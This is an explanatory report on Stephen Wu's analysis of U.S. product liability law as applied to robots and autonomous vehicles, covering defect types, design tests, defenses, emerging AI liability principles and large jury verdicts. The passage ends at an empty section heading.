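# Stephen S. Wu on U.S. product liability law for robots and autonomous systems

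## Who is Stephen Wu, and what must an injured person prove under American product liability law?

Stephen S. Wu is a Silicon Valley lawyer who has written and spoken since the early 2010s about product liability for robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. Under product liability law, which is mostly state law in the United States, makers and sellers are responsible for harm their products cause. Wu mainly argues that makers of autonomous machines can already be sued under this law for defective design and inadequate warnings. He believes that the largest awards come from angry juries, and that a maker can reduce the risk by starting safety work early and documenting it.

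### Career and main works

Wu is a shareholder at Silicon Valley Law Group and chaired the American Bar Association (ABA) Section of Science & Technology Law in 2010–2011, according to AIPLA's *Wu, Stephen*, a professional biography. Much of Wu's earlier career was in information security, including time as the second in-house attorney at the internet-security company VeriSign. *Stephen Wu*, a profile from Santa Clara University's law school, lists seven books on information security law and Wu's role in co-founding the ABA section's Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Committee. Wu also founded and chairs the ABA's AI and Robotics National Institute, a yearly training event for lawyers. The ABA's page for the October 12–13, 2026 Institute quotes Wu as calling the danger of superintelligent AI "the most important story in the world right now", a view separate from Wu's liability work.

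Wu's work on robot liability effectively begins with "Risk Management in Commercializing Robots", a paper he presented in April 2013 at We Robot, a conference on robotics and law. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes it as a practical paper, which covers topics from the legal theories a plaintiff might use to the steps a maker can take before anyone sues. Wu's security background shows in his warning that robot makers might be paying too little attention to hacking and unreliable suppliers.

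In the same year, Wu published a chapter in *Robotik und Gesetzgebung* (2013) ("Robotics and Legislation"), edited by Hilgendorf and Günther. The book grew out of a May 2012 conference in Bielefeld, Germany, where lawyers, engineers and philosophers debated how far current law could handle robots and what new rules might look like, according to the AI and Robot Law Research Centre's *Robotics and Legislation*. The German National Library's entry for the book lists 398 pages and papers in German and English, but does not name Wu's chapter. Only a bibliographic record was available for the chapter, so this report cannot describe what Wu argued there.

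In April 2014, Wu and three co-authors, including David Beyer, followed with a second We Robot paper, on liability and insurance for commercial drones. *Product Liability Issues in the U.S. and Associated Risk Management* (Wu, 2015) sets out the law claim by claim. Wu wrote this chapter for a Daimler and Benz Foundation volume on autonomous driving, which had an English edition in 2016. The chapter addresses a manufacturer, possibly a foreign one, that wants to sell self-driving cars in the United States.

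*AI Product Liability Issues and Associated Risk Management*, Wu's chapter in a 2019 ABA book on the law of artificial intelligence, widened the advice from cars to robots and AI systems generally. The chapter describes a poll at the 2012 Driverless Car Summit, an industry meeting, where the audience picked "legal issues" as the chief obstacle to self-driving cars. Wu admits that the poll was unscientific. It also combined the cost of complying with regulations with the fear of being sued, so Wu can only suspect that people worried more about being sued. A 2020 article by Wu treated the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about harming one person to save several, as a question of a car maker's liability.

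Robots fall under the same product liability rules as cars, drugs and hand tools. At the 2013 conference, an audience member asked what was specific to robotics in the risks Wu had described. Robohub reports that Wu and the paper's commentator, Julie Martin, agreed that the general questions were not necessarily unique to the field. The rules are easiest to understand when applied to a hand tool.

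### Strict liability under Section 402A

The law that Wu describes took shape largely through road accidents. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a mail coach broke down and threw its driver. An English court rejected the driver's claim because the contractor who had promised to keep the coach in repair had not made that promise to him. The driver lacked what lawyers call "privity", a direct contract between the injured person and the defendant. American courts of the time commonly cited British decisions as precedent.

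Two American car cases weakened the privity requirement. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, New York's highest court upheld a verdict for a car owner who was thrown from his Buick when a wooden wheel collapsed, apparently at about eight miles an hour. He could sue Buick even though he had bought the car from a retailer. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*, the steering failed while the buyer's wife was driving, and the New Jersey Supreme Court let the couple recover from both Chrysler and the dealer. The court rejected defenses based on lack of privity, a warranty disclaimer, and a contractual cap on liability.

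Strict product liability goes further and drops the need to show that anyone was careless. The maker or seller pays for harm from a defective product, however much care went into it. Most states that have the rule model it on Section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. A Restatement is an influential summary of American common law by the American Law Institute, which courts may adopt but need not.) Wu cites a treatise's estimate that more than three quarters of American jurisdictions have taken in all or part of the section, each in its own version. Under it the plaintiff has to prove five things:

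1. The defendant sold the product.
2. Selling products of that kind is the defendant's business.
3. The product was already defective, and unreasonably dangerous, when the defendant parted with it.
4. The seller expected the product to reach the user without substantial change, and it did.
5. The defect was the "proximate cause" of the injury, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to attach responsibility to it.

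Wu's chapter gives the example of a hammer whose head flies off the first time someone uses it. He uses it only to explain one kind of warranty, but it can illustrate every claim. Suppose a carpenter buys a new hammer at a hardware store, and on the first swing the head comes off and breaks a helper's jaw.

The helper can easily prove the first two elements, since the store and the manufacturer are both in the business of selling hammers. A neighbor who had sold the carpenter an old hammer at a yard sale would not meet the second element. The fourth would matter if the carpenter had shaved down the handle before using the hammer, and the fifth would matter if the helper had broken the jaw in a fall a minute earlier. In most serious cases, the parties will spend their money on the third element, whether the product was defective.

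Wu calls strict liability the easiest claim for a plaintiff to prove. In the hammer example, the helper does not have to find out what went wrong at the factory or who should have noticed, and it does not matter that the helper did not buy the hammer. The helper can also sue almost every business in the chain of distribution, from the supplier of a component to the retailer, which helps if the manufacturer is bankrupt or abroad.

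Strict liability is not always the easiest claim to prove, though. Some states do not recognize it, so an injured person there has to rely on negligence or warranty. Even where the claim exists, proving that a whole design is defective usually requires paid experts, and under some of the tests courts use, the outcome again depends partly on what a sensible maker would have done. The advantage over negligence is largest when a single unit was made incorrectly and smallest when the complaint is about the design.

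### Three kinds of defect

A plaintiff can call a product defective in three ways, and may plead more than one of them in the same suit.

A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit or batch depart from its intended design. The carpenter's hammer was designed with a steel wedge that spreads the wood and grips the head, but the machine left the wedge out of this one. The helper's lawyer can largely prove the defect by comparing the broken hammer with a sound one from the same production line.

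A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every unit built to that design shares it. Here the drawings never called for a wedge, and the maker relied on glue. The broken hammer now matches all the others, so comparing it with them can't reveal the defect. The plaintiff has to argue that the hammer should have been designed differently. Wu notes that plaintiffs often bring an expert to explain what is wrong with the design and try to show that an alternative would have prevented the accident. The maker also has much more at stake, because a jury that finds the design defective has in effect found every hammer built to it defective.

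A product has a failure-to-warn defect when its warnings or instructions are missing or inadequate. For example, a glue might hold well in normal conditions but fail after a few weeks in a hot van, with no mention of heat on the label. The plaintiff would have to prove that the warnings did not adequately reduce the risk, or that the instructions did not properly explain how to use the product. *Balancing Liabilities in Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* (2017), a law-journal article, describes the duty as covering foreseeable risks, so a maker need not warn about a danger that nobody could have anticipated.

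Wu expects design and warning claims, rather than manufacturing claims, to be the main worry for makers of autonomous vehicles. American courts define design defects less uniformly than manufacturing or warning defects.

### Five tests for a defective design

States disagree about when a design counts as defective. Wu lists five approaches:

- **Consumer expectations.** A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Courts typically use this test where the potential for injury is plain from the nature of the product. The hammer is an ideal case: everybody expects the head to stay on, and a juror needs no engineer to say so.
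- **Risk-utility.** A design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits to the consumer or the public. The glued hammer is cheaper, and that counts in its favor.
- **The product manufacturer test.** The jury imagines a reasonably prudent manufacturer or seller who knows about the dangerous condition, and asks whether that firm would still have put the product on the market.
- **A combination test.** This may, in certain situations, shift the burden of proof, so that the maker has to show that the product was not defective.
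- **The ultimate issue approach.** The jury has discretion to decide whether the design is defective.

Some invented numbers show how the risk-utility test works. Say a wedge adds 10 cents to the cost of each hammer, and that without it one hammer in 100,000 injures someone, with an average loss of $50,000. Leaving out the wedge then saves 10 cents a hammer and costs 50 cents a hammer in expected injuries ($50,000 divided by 100,000), so the design fails. If the head came off only one hammer in a million, the expected injuries would cost 5 cents and the design would pass. Real cases rarely offer figures this clean, and the two sides' experts will fight over each of them. (A company that did this sum in its own files before the accident may also find that a jury hates it, which is a large part of Wu's account of big verdicts.)

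The product manufacturer test resembles negligence because both refer to a reasonable firm. A negligence claim depends on how the maker behaved given what it knew or should have known. Under the manufacturer test, however, the jury imagines a reasonable firm that knew of the danger from the start, so it is a weak defense for the maker to say it had no idea the glue would fail.

For the combination test, *Balancing Liabilities in Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* describes a risk-benefit rule that shifts the burden of proof. Once the plaintiff proves that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the maker is liable unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the laboratory tests on glue and wedges are inconclusive, the helper loses under ordinary risk-utility balancing, where the plaintiff bears the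 burden of proof, but wins under the shifted burden.

Wu lists the five tests without saying which states, or how many, use each. If a company sells the same hammer everywhere, the design can be lawful in one state and defective in another on identical facts, so it is prudent for the company to design for the least favorable test. The ultimate issue approach is probably the hardest of the five to plan around, because it gives engineers no formula for checking a design in advance.

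### Negligence

Plaintiffs often add a negligence claim as an alternative. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. According to Wu, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, either to provide a reasonably safe product or to warn of dangerous defects, that the defendant's conduct fell short of that duty, and that this conduct proximately caused the injury. The conduct is judged against that of a hypothetical reasonable person. Like a strict liability claim, a negligence claim can concern the product's design, manufacturing or warnings.

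Under strict liability the jury looks at the hammer itself, but for negligence it looks at how the people who made it behaved, so the helper needs evidence from inside the company. That evidence could include whether anyone pull-tested the heads, whether other customers had sent back hammers with loose ones, and who read those customers' letters. If the factory tested a sample from every batch and kept good records, but one hammer without a wedge still slipped through, the maker has a fair defense to negligence and very little defense to strict liability.

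Negligence is harder to prove than strict liability, but plaintiffs still have reasons to claim it. Some states do not have strict liability. A lawyer who has to prove carelessness also gets to show the jury how the company behaved, and Wu thinks a defendant's conduct is what moves juries to make very large awards.

### Breach of warranty

A warranty claim is based on a promise about the product. In most states, a plaintiff can add one to a product liability suit. The plaintiff must typically prove that the defendant made a warranty, that the product did not meet it at the time of sale, and that the defect proximately caused an injury and resulting damage. The plaintiff does not have to prove fault, so a seller who honestly believed the promise is still liable for breaking it.

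Express warranties are promises the seller made, aloud or in writing, in a contract, brochure or advertisement. "Head guaranteed for life" on the hammer's packaging would be one. The law imposes implied warranties whatever the seller said. The implied warranty of merchantability requires goods to be fit for their ordinary purpose. Wu's hammer is an example, because a buyer is entitled to expect its head to survive the first use. Wu considers this the warranty that plaintiffs are most likely to invoke against sellers of autonomous vehicles.

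The implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose is narrower. It arises when the seller knows what the buyer wants the product for and the buyer relies on the seller's skill in choosing it. Wu's example is a customer who asks a truck dealer for a pickup that can tow a trailer through off-road mountain country. By recommending a truck, the dealer implicitly warrants that it can do this. Likewise, if the carpenter asks the store clerk for a hammer to break up masonry and the clerk recommends a light one meant for picture hooks, the hammer could breach this warranty even if it is merchantable.

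Warranty claims face defenses that strict liability claims do not. The seller may be able to disclaim warranties, argue that the plaintiff failed to give notice of the breach, or argue that the two had no direct contract (the privity defense). Wu says that these defenses vary in effectiveness, and that in most jurisdictions purchasers and their family members can now sue companies further up the supply chain without a direct contract. The privity defense is therefore unlikely to defeat the carpenter's claim. The helper, who is neither the buyer nor a relative, is outside the group Wu describes and would do better to rely on strict liability.

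### Consumer protection statutes

One person has a broken jaw, but thousands of others may own the same model of glued hammer. Even if the head of their hammer has never moved, nobody would pay much for it after the news reports. Their loss is purely financial, and tort law is poorly suited to it. Under the economic loss doctrine, a defendant can defeat a product liability tort claim when there is no bodily injury and no damage to property other than the product itself.

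Consumer protection statutes help fill that gap. Wu gives three examples from California: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices; the False Advertising Law, which covers untrue or misleading advertising; and the Consumer Legal Remedies Act, which bans a list of specific practices, such as misrepresenting a product's qualities. A plaintiff typically has to prove that the defendant violated the statute and that the violation injured a consumer. Some states don't allow personal injury claims under such laws, so the helper might get nothing from them, while the owners of the unbroken hammers could seek the value they had lost. A plaintiff could also, in principle, sue for fraud if the seller made false statements about the hammer, though Wu notes that fraud is the claim plaintiffs use least in product cases.

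## How does Wu apply this law to machines that act on their own?

Wu's account of autonomous vehicles (AVs) starts with a list of possible defects. When Wu published it in 2015, there were no suits against AV makers to learn from, so Wu based the list on the history of car litigation, conversations with people in the industry, and his own judgment. (Suits have followed, including *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerned a driver-assistance system.) Some of the defects could occur in any car, and others only in a car that drives itself.

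### Old defects and new ones

Wu expects existing law and litigation methods to cover the defects that self-driving cars share with ordinary cars. A car's metal can be too thin, or its center of gravity so high that it rolls over. Electrical parts can wear out early, and software unrelated to driving can have bugs or let hackers in. Wu was once involved in a case about a tie rod, part of the steering linkage, in which the plaintiff claimed that ordinary wear had fatigued the metal until it broke.

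The new defects are in the equipment that replaces the driver. Wu's simplest example is a weak mounting for a LIDAR unit, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. If the mounting fails, the car may suddenly lose its sensor data and crash. The electronics behind the sensors and driving controls can also fail. Lawyers can probably treat these hardware failures much like the tie rod, because an engineer can examine the broken part and explain what was wrong. Wu finds the driving software more interesting, and perhaps more worrying.

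A car's software first needs data, and Wu worries about designs that rely on too little data, or on data that are inaccurate, imprecise or slow to arrive. At 40 miles an hour a car covers about 59 feet every second, so if the data are half a second old, the car is about 29 feet past the position its software is using.

The software must then identify what the data represent. Wu's example is a car that fails to recognize a pedestrian. The sensors may have detected the person while the software misclassified the shape as a shadow. A plaintiff's expert would have to establish whether the sensors or the software failed, because a better sensor wouldn't necessarily fix bad recognition.

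Next comes the driving itself. Wu lists designs that can't safely turn, merge, stay in lane or keep their distance, and cars that change speed or direction unpredictably. A car might brake hard for no reason with a truck close behind it, for instance. Collision avoidance is a separate item on the list. Here the car may have recognized the pedestrian in time, but it brakes too late or swerves the wrong way. (Wu also expects suits over software that deliberately picks whom to hit when a crash is unavoidable.)

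Wu's lists for both ordinary cars and AVs include security holes. These are more dangerous in an AV, because an intruder who reaches the driving software might be able to steer the car.

Wu's remaining example is a poor handover from the computer to the human. A car that switches to manual mode has to alert the driver first and make the change safely. John Villasenor, in a 2014 paper for the think tank Brookings, imagines a lawsuit over such a handover. The car automates at least two main controls, but the driver must be ready to take over "on short notice". That phrase comes from the federal road-safety regulator's definition, which doesn't specify how much notice is required. The driver reacts too slowly and someone gets hurt. The injured person argues that the car should have given more warning. The maker replies that the warning was long enough, and that a longer one would require very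 expensive sensors for too little benefit.

### Why Wu expects design and warning claims

Wu names design defects and failure to warn as the greatest concerns in AV litigation but doesn't explain why. One reason may be that most of the software failures on the list come from decisions that engineers make once and the company then copies into every car. A foundry will always produce an occasional bad wheel, but copies of a program are normally identical, so if the program fails to detect pedestrians at dusk, every car in the fleet will probably fail to detect them.

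Many of these cars will drive themselves only some of the time, so the maker has to warn owners about their limits. Villasenor's Brookings paper quotes Mercedes-Benz telling drivers to watch the traffic even with its automatic-braking system switched on, and predicts many such warnings. It also describes a less settled duty to warn about risks the maker discovers after the sale. The maker can often send out a software fix as well as a warning, but then has to choose between releasing the fix quickly and testing it properly.

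Autonomous machines will still have manufacturing defects. Wu mentions counterfeit or faulty components from suppliers, and Villasenor shows that even software can have a manufacturing defect. For example, a company might ship its cars with well-tested braking software but accidentally install a flawed prototype version in one of them. This car is like the hammer that left the factory without its wedge, and the plaintiff's lawyer can compare its software with the version in all the others. If the released version had the same flaw, the plaintiff would have to argue that the design was defective.

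### Defenses when nobody is driving

Most defenses in product cases concern the plaintiff's own conduct. The maker may argue that the plaintiff was careless, misused or modified the product, or "assumed the risk" of an obvious danger, such as being hit by a ball on a golf course. Wu thinks carelessness and assumption of risk will be of limited use against people riding in AVs. Somebody who wasn't controlling the car can't have driven it carelessly, and once AVs are on general sale, a seller can't realistically claim that the buyer accepted the risk of new and untested technology.

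This reasoning works best for cars that don't need a human to drive or supervise them. If the driver has to stay ready to take over, the manufacturer can still argue that the driver was distracted, for example by a phone.

Makers also have other defenses. Wu expects some owners to modify their cars or abuse the sensors for fun, and a maker can point to that after a crash. It can also blame a pedestrian who darts out faster than "any human or machine could react", though that defense will apply to fewer crashes as machines react faster.

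The other key defense Wu describes is "state of the art", in which the manufacturer argues that no safer design was technologically feasible at the time of sale. Only some states accept it. In those states, the date of sale could decide an autonomous vehicle case, because a sensor that nobody could build when the car was sold may be standard equipment by the time of the trial.

### Tracing fault among suppliers

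An AV or robot usually combines the work of several companies. *Helping Hands?* (2014), an article about workplace robots in the trade magazine Risk & Insurance, quotes Wu on how a business that uses robots would investigate an accident. The cause might be the business's own premises, or it might be the robot's hardware, firmware (low-level code built into the hardware), operating system, application software, or some component of these. Wu also mentions data providers, such as a company that supplies maps.

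The article distinguishes closed robots, which a company builds for one purpose (such as vacuuming), from open robots, for which independent developers can write applications. Each outside developer who writes an application for an open robot is another possible defendant. David Beyer, who co-wrote the 2014 drone paper with Wu, predicts in the article that plaintiffs will sue everyone involved, the defendants will blame each other, and a jury will have to decide.

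This may be less of an obstacle for an injured pedestrian than it sounds, because under strict liability the pedestrian can sue the company that sold the finished car and let it argue with its suppliers about who pays. The pedestrian still has to prove that the car was defective, which may be difficult if nobody can work out what failed.

The drone paper, *Risk, Product Liability Trends, Triggers, and Insurance in Commercial Aerial Robots*, addresses an even harder problem, estimating the risk before any accident. Wu and the co-authors expected drone makers and operators to face claims in strict liability, negligence, warranty and unfair trade practices, but they said the size of the risk was entirely unknown for lack of historical data. They relied mainly on military accident records, along with some mishaps in domestic airspace. Military records are a doubtful guide to commercial drones,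 which fly different missions in different places, but insurers had little else to use.

### A missing sensor at $300 and at $900

In an invented case, a company sells 100,000 AVs, and one of them fails to detect a pedestrian at night and kills her. An extra sensor would have detected her. The sensor costs $300 per vehicle, or $30 million for the fleet. It would prevent five deaths over the life of the fleet, and the experts value preventing each death at $13 million, for a total benefit of $65 million. Under the risk-utility test, the design without the sensor is defective.

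If the sensor costs $900 per vehicle, the total is $90 million and the design now passes the test, although the car and the accident are the same. The break-even price is $650 per vehicle ($65 million divided by 100,000).

In practice the five deaths would be the hardest number to establish, for the same reason that the drone paper had to borrow military data. At $300 per vehicle, the sensor is worth fitting if it prevents three deaths ($39 million) and not if it prevents two ($26 million). The two sides' experts could easily disagree by that much. (How a jury reacts to a company that puts a price on deaths is another matter.)

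If the pedestrian's family sues for negligence instead, the jury has to decide whether a reasonable company would have fitted the sensor. A reasonable company that knew these figures would have fitted it at $300 but not at $900, so in this case the answer is the same as under strict liability.

The two claims can have different outcomes when the company didn't know the figures. Suppose careful testing before the launch suggested that the sensor would prevent only one death. The company would then expect to spend $30 million for a benefit of $13 million, so it acted reasonably and the negligence claim probably fails. Under the product manufacturer test, though, the company's ignorance is a weak defense, and the jury could still find the design defective. The consumer-expectations test could also produce a different result, because even at $900, jurors might decide that an ordinary buyer expects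 a self-driving car not to run over someone crossing in front of it. The dealer did nothing careless, so it would be liable only under the strict rule.

For the carmaker in a risk-utility state, much of the difference between strict liability and negligence is who pays for harm from dangers that nobody could reasonably have known about.

### The Third Restatement

The American Law Institute's Third Restatement on product liability, published in 1998, narrows the difference further. Under Section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. In the invented case, the alternative design is the car with the extra sensor. Because the risks must be foreseeable, the company whose careful tests pointed to a single death can argue that nobody could have foreseen the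 other four. In a Brookings paper, Villasenor calls liability under this framework "more akin to negligence" than to strict liability, and expects more courts to adopt the framework.

Wu's 2015 chapter doesn't discuss any of this. Its footnotes and references cite only Section 402A of the Second Restatement and never mention the Third. Wu does say that plaintiffs often try to prove that an alternative design would have prevented the accident, but presents this as a common practice rather than a requirement. This is a gap in a guide for manufacturers, because Wu's description of strict liability as the easiest claim to prove is unreliable for design cases in a state that follows Section 2(b), and Wu expects design cases to matter most.

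AVs create a further problem for the Third Restatement. According to an abstract on the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page, the Third Restatement treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended, on the view that virtually all malfunctions come from manufacturing defects. This made the consumer-expectations test seem redundant. But an AV can run someone over while executing exactly the code its manufacturer intended to ship. Most people would call that a malfunction, even though the AV has no manufacturing defect.

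### Is software a product?

A car is plainly a product, but the question is harder when the suit is against a company that supplied only the driving software or the maps. If a court decides that the company provided a service, the plaintiff has to prove negligence.

Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, says the drafters of the Third Restatement left this question to the courts because there were too few cases on software at the time. He was speaking on a podcast transcribed in Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026). Courts have since moved toward treating software as a product. Geistfeld points to the spring 2026 verdicts in suits over social media addiction, which plaintiffs brought as product liability cases about defective algorithms. An abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026) also describes American courts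 as increasingly applying product liability to AI systems.

The law isn't settled, however. In the early social media cases, courts treated complaints about content as complaints about a service, and complaints about how the platform delivered it as closer to product claims. Geistfeld objects that this distinction doesn't work for AI models, because everything they produce is information. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) offers states a model bill that would declare the most advanced AI models to be products. Such a bill would be largely unnecessary if courts already agreed that they are.

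The problem is probably smaller for the vehicles Wu discusses, because their software is part of a physical object and the complaint is about how that object moved. Before turning to AI in general, Geistfeld studied autonomous vehicle crashes and found that existing doctrine worked for them, though applying it felt like a test of everything Geistfeld knew about product liability.

### What the American Law Institute has proposed

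According to the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute's Council approved a project on AI liability in October 2024. The project covers bodily injury and property damage, the same harms that concern Wu. Geistfeld is drafting it with Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale. They are writing "principles" rather than a Restatement because there are still too few AI cases to restate.

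Only members and project participants can read the drafts, but Geistfeld described their main principles in the Consumer Finance Monitor interview. The first is that ordinary tort law applies to AI models and systems. Another is that anyone who distributes, provides or releases a model or system must take reasonable care.

On products and services, Geistfeld first explains why it mattered that products were physical objects. The maker's safety decisions are built into the object, so a court can judge it without judging the maker's conduct. The reporters then have to specify which kinds of information share this feature. Their first attempt got a lukewarm reception, and they rewrote it before a meeting that the American Law Institute scheduled for June 26, 2026.

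The drafters also answer Wu's question about suppliers by assigning duties according to what each company can control. The developer of an underlying AI model is responsible for its training data, since companies that build on the model can't change that data. A company that trains the model further for a special use is responsible for the data it adds. Whoever can watch the system in use is responsible for monitoring it. The drafters will address users' liability in a later round.

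The whole project could easily take a decade, Geistfeld says, though courts may cite preliminary drafts well before then.

### Machines that learn after the sale

Under Section 402A, liability depends on the product's condition when it left the seller, which is hard to apply to a machine that keeps changing. In the 2014 Risk & Insurance article, Drew Haaser of the insurance broker Marsh gives the example of a welding robot that senses the properties of the metal and adapts its welds. If it adapts wrongly, it isn't obvious whether anyone designed the bad weld.

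In a 2026 article for CLM about humanoid robots in homes, product liability litigator Ian Stewart doubts that courts will easily identify the "design" a plaintiff is attacking if a robot's decision-making changes through continuous learning after purchase. Stewart thinks failure to warn may be the most immediately usable claim. One home robot, NEO, works on its own only about 60–70% of the time and relies on a remote human operator for the rest, which buyers may not realize.

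The design problem looks manageable in many cases. If the maker trains the software centrally and sends out fixed versions, an expert can test the version that was running at the time of the accident. If each robot learns separately, the plaintiff can argue that the maker designed the learning process and chose its limits, and that this design was already defective when the robot was sold. Geistfeld similarly argues that a maker has to foresee the general kinds of risk an adaptive system creates, but not exactly what it will do.

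Another difficulty is that nobody may be able to explain why a neural network did what it did. Geistfeld thinks this often won't matter. Where an AI system takes over a human's job, a jury could compare its behavior with that of a reasonable person, much as it judges people without knowing what they were thinking. Geistfeld limits this test to systems meant to save labor rather than improve safety, so it doesn't fit AVs neatly, since Wu expects them to prevent many more accidents than they cause. If an extra sensor would have saved a pedestrian, a manufacturer would have a weak defense in arguing that a careful human driver wouldn't have seen her either.

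Geistfeld suspects that courts will need targeted rules of strict liability for cases where the inner workings do matter. The drafters haven't yet dealt with causation in depth, and Geistfeld expects it to be among the most contentious issues.

### Does the law need to change?

In *Sophisticated Robots* (2014), Hubbard, a tort law professor at the University of South Carolina, considers robots that are large and mobile enough to hurt people. Hubbard argues that existing law strikes a fair balance between safety and innovation and doesn't need fundamental change. Hubbard rejects no-fault insurance, which some critics propose because they fear that victims will go uncompensated. Hubbard also rejects immunity for makers and federal rules that override state liability law, which other critics propose because they fear that lawsuits will stifle robotics. Villasenor likewise considers broad new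 liability statutes unnecessary for autonomous vehicles.

Stewart disagrees, arguing that existing theories assume products behave predictably. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Weil's concern is broader than Hubbard's, so both could be right.

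Hubbard's argument is most convincing for the sort of accident Wu has in mind, where a company sold a machine that injured someone and an expert can test what went wrong. Past robot lawsuits offer the argument only limited support. Hubbard notes that suits over industrial robots have had little success, but designers generally keep those robots away from people with barriers and automatic stops, whereas a self-driving car has to share the road with pedestrians.

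## Why does Wu expect very large verdicts, and what should makers do about them?

In Wu's worst case, lawsuits drive some makers of autonomous machines out of business and scare others away, and the public never gets machines that would have saved lives. He also worries about one defect or cyberattack hitting a whole fleet at once. Wu imagines every autonomous vehicle under a single control center in New York crashing at the same time, and thinks the harm could easily exceed that of the September 11 attacks.

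### How big is the threat?

The evidence that liability is the chief obstacle to AVs is fairly weak. Wu admits that the 2012 summit poll proves little. He also cites two 2014 reports, by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and by the University of Texas, which list product liability among the top obstacles. The poll and the reports show what people feared before there were any AV verdicts.

In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), Marchant and Bazzi cited an estimate that crash liability, if makers passed it on to buyers, would make up between 5% and 34% of the yearly cost of owning an AV. (Marchant teaches law and Bazzi computer science, both at Arizona State University.) The inputs were admittedly rough guesses, and the range is so wide that liability could be either a nuisance or a serious deterrent. Still, it did not stop Waymo from starting to sell rides in its self-driving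 cars in a Phoenix suburb in 2018.

### Angry jurors

Wu attributes the largest awards to jurors' anger. If the evidence persuades jurors that a company put profit above safety, they think paying for the victim's losses is too little, and a huge award is their only way to tell the company so. Such an award usually consists mostly of punitive damages, which the jury adds to punish and deter, rather than compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss.

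Wu draws the idea largely from a 2004 article on juror anger by Robert Minick and Dorothy Kagehiro in *For the Defense*, a magazine for defense lawyers, and illustrates it with a few famous cases. He picked those cases for the size of their verdicts, so they can show how a very large verdict comes about but not how common such verdicts are.

### What Ford's memo was about

In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and the fire permanently disfigured her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. According to the appeal opinion in Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages*, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensatory damages and $125 million in punitive damages. A judge later cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

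According to Wu, Ford knew that a rear-end crash could split the Pinto's gas tank and that an $11 part would have prevented the accident. Ford left the part out after a calculation that put a dollar value on the lives it would save, and the jury found this odious.

The law professor Gary Schwartz disputed this usual version of the story in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). He found that the notorious memo concerned American cars in general, according to a summary in Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged ‘Ford’*, a blog critical of litigation. The economist Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, cites Schwartz to add that the memo dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end crashes, and that Ford wrote it in anticipation of a federal safety regulation. Ford estimated that the design change would cost $137.5 million and bring $49.6 million in benefits, valuing each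 burn death at $200,000.

The well-known $11 figure probably comes from the same memo. Dividing $137.5 million by $11 gives exactly 12.5 million vehicles, which seems to be the whole American market rather than just the Pinto. If so, $11 was the cost per car of protection in rollovers, and it is little evidence of what would have saved Lilly Gray.

Viscusi writes that the plaintiffs' side used the analysis in court to portray Ford as callous, but does not say that the jurors saw the memo itself. So the Pinto case is weaker support for Wu than it first looks. Evidence that Ford knew the tank was weak and put off fixing it could have angered the jury without any memo.

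General Motors provides a better example, though Wu doesn't use it. In a 1973 memo, GM engineer Edward Ivey calculated that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car, also valuing each death at $200,000. He added that a human life was "really beyond value". In 1999 a Los Angeles jury heard the case of six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs said moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the trial judge later cut to about $1.1 billion. One juror complained to reporters that people were "just like numbers" to GM. Marchant and Bazzi note there is no evidence GM ever used the memo in its decisions.

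### Vioxx, Toyota and the GM ignition switch

Wu's next example is the painkiller Vioxx. Robert Ernst died after taking it for eight months, and a Texas jury awarded his widow, Carol, $253.5 million against the manufacturer, Merck. The jurors had seen internal documents showing that Merck knew of a heart attack risk before it began marketing the drug. The verdict fits Wu's account well, but an appeals court overturned it.

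The Toyota case is closer to autonomous machines, because the dispute was about software. Drivers reported that their cars sped up without warning and would not stop, and some reports linked 89 deaths to the problem. Government investigators found no evidence that a design flaw was responsible. Michael Barr, an expert witness, later examined the software and concluded that it had malfunctioned in one of the cars. He testified in an Oklahoma case, *Bookout v. Toyota*, where the jury awarded $1.5 million to the driver and another $1.5 million to the relatives of a passenger killed in the crash. Toyota settled before the same jury could consider punitive damages.

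Toyota later paid $1.6 billion to owners for financial losses, $1.2 billion to settle possible criminal charges, $65 million in fines and $25.5 million to shareholders, or about $2.9 billion in all. Wu thought the total might pass $4 billion once the injury suits were settled.

In the GM case, ignition switches in some small cars could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the power steering and airbags. GM first acknowledged 13 deaths, and Viscusi reports that the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims by January 2015. According to an internal email, a sturdier switch would cost 90 cents and save 10 to 15 cents on warranty repairs. GM's recalls cost it nearly $4 billion in 2014, and it expected to pay another $400–600 million to victims' families.

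Juries awarded hardly any of the money that Toyota and GM paid. Wu plausibly suggests that the *Bookout* verdict may have pushed Toyota to settle, but recalls and criminal penalties would have been expensive even without angry jurors. The two cases are stronger evidence that ignoring a defect is expensive than that jurors' anger makes it expensive.

### An experiment on cost-benefit analysis

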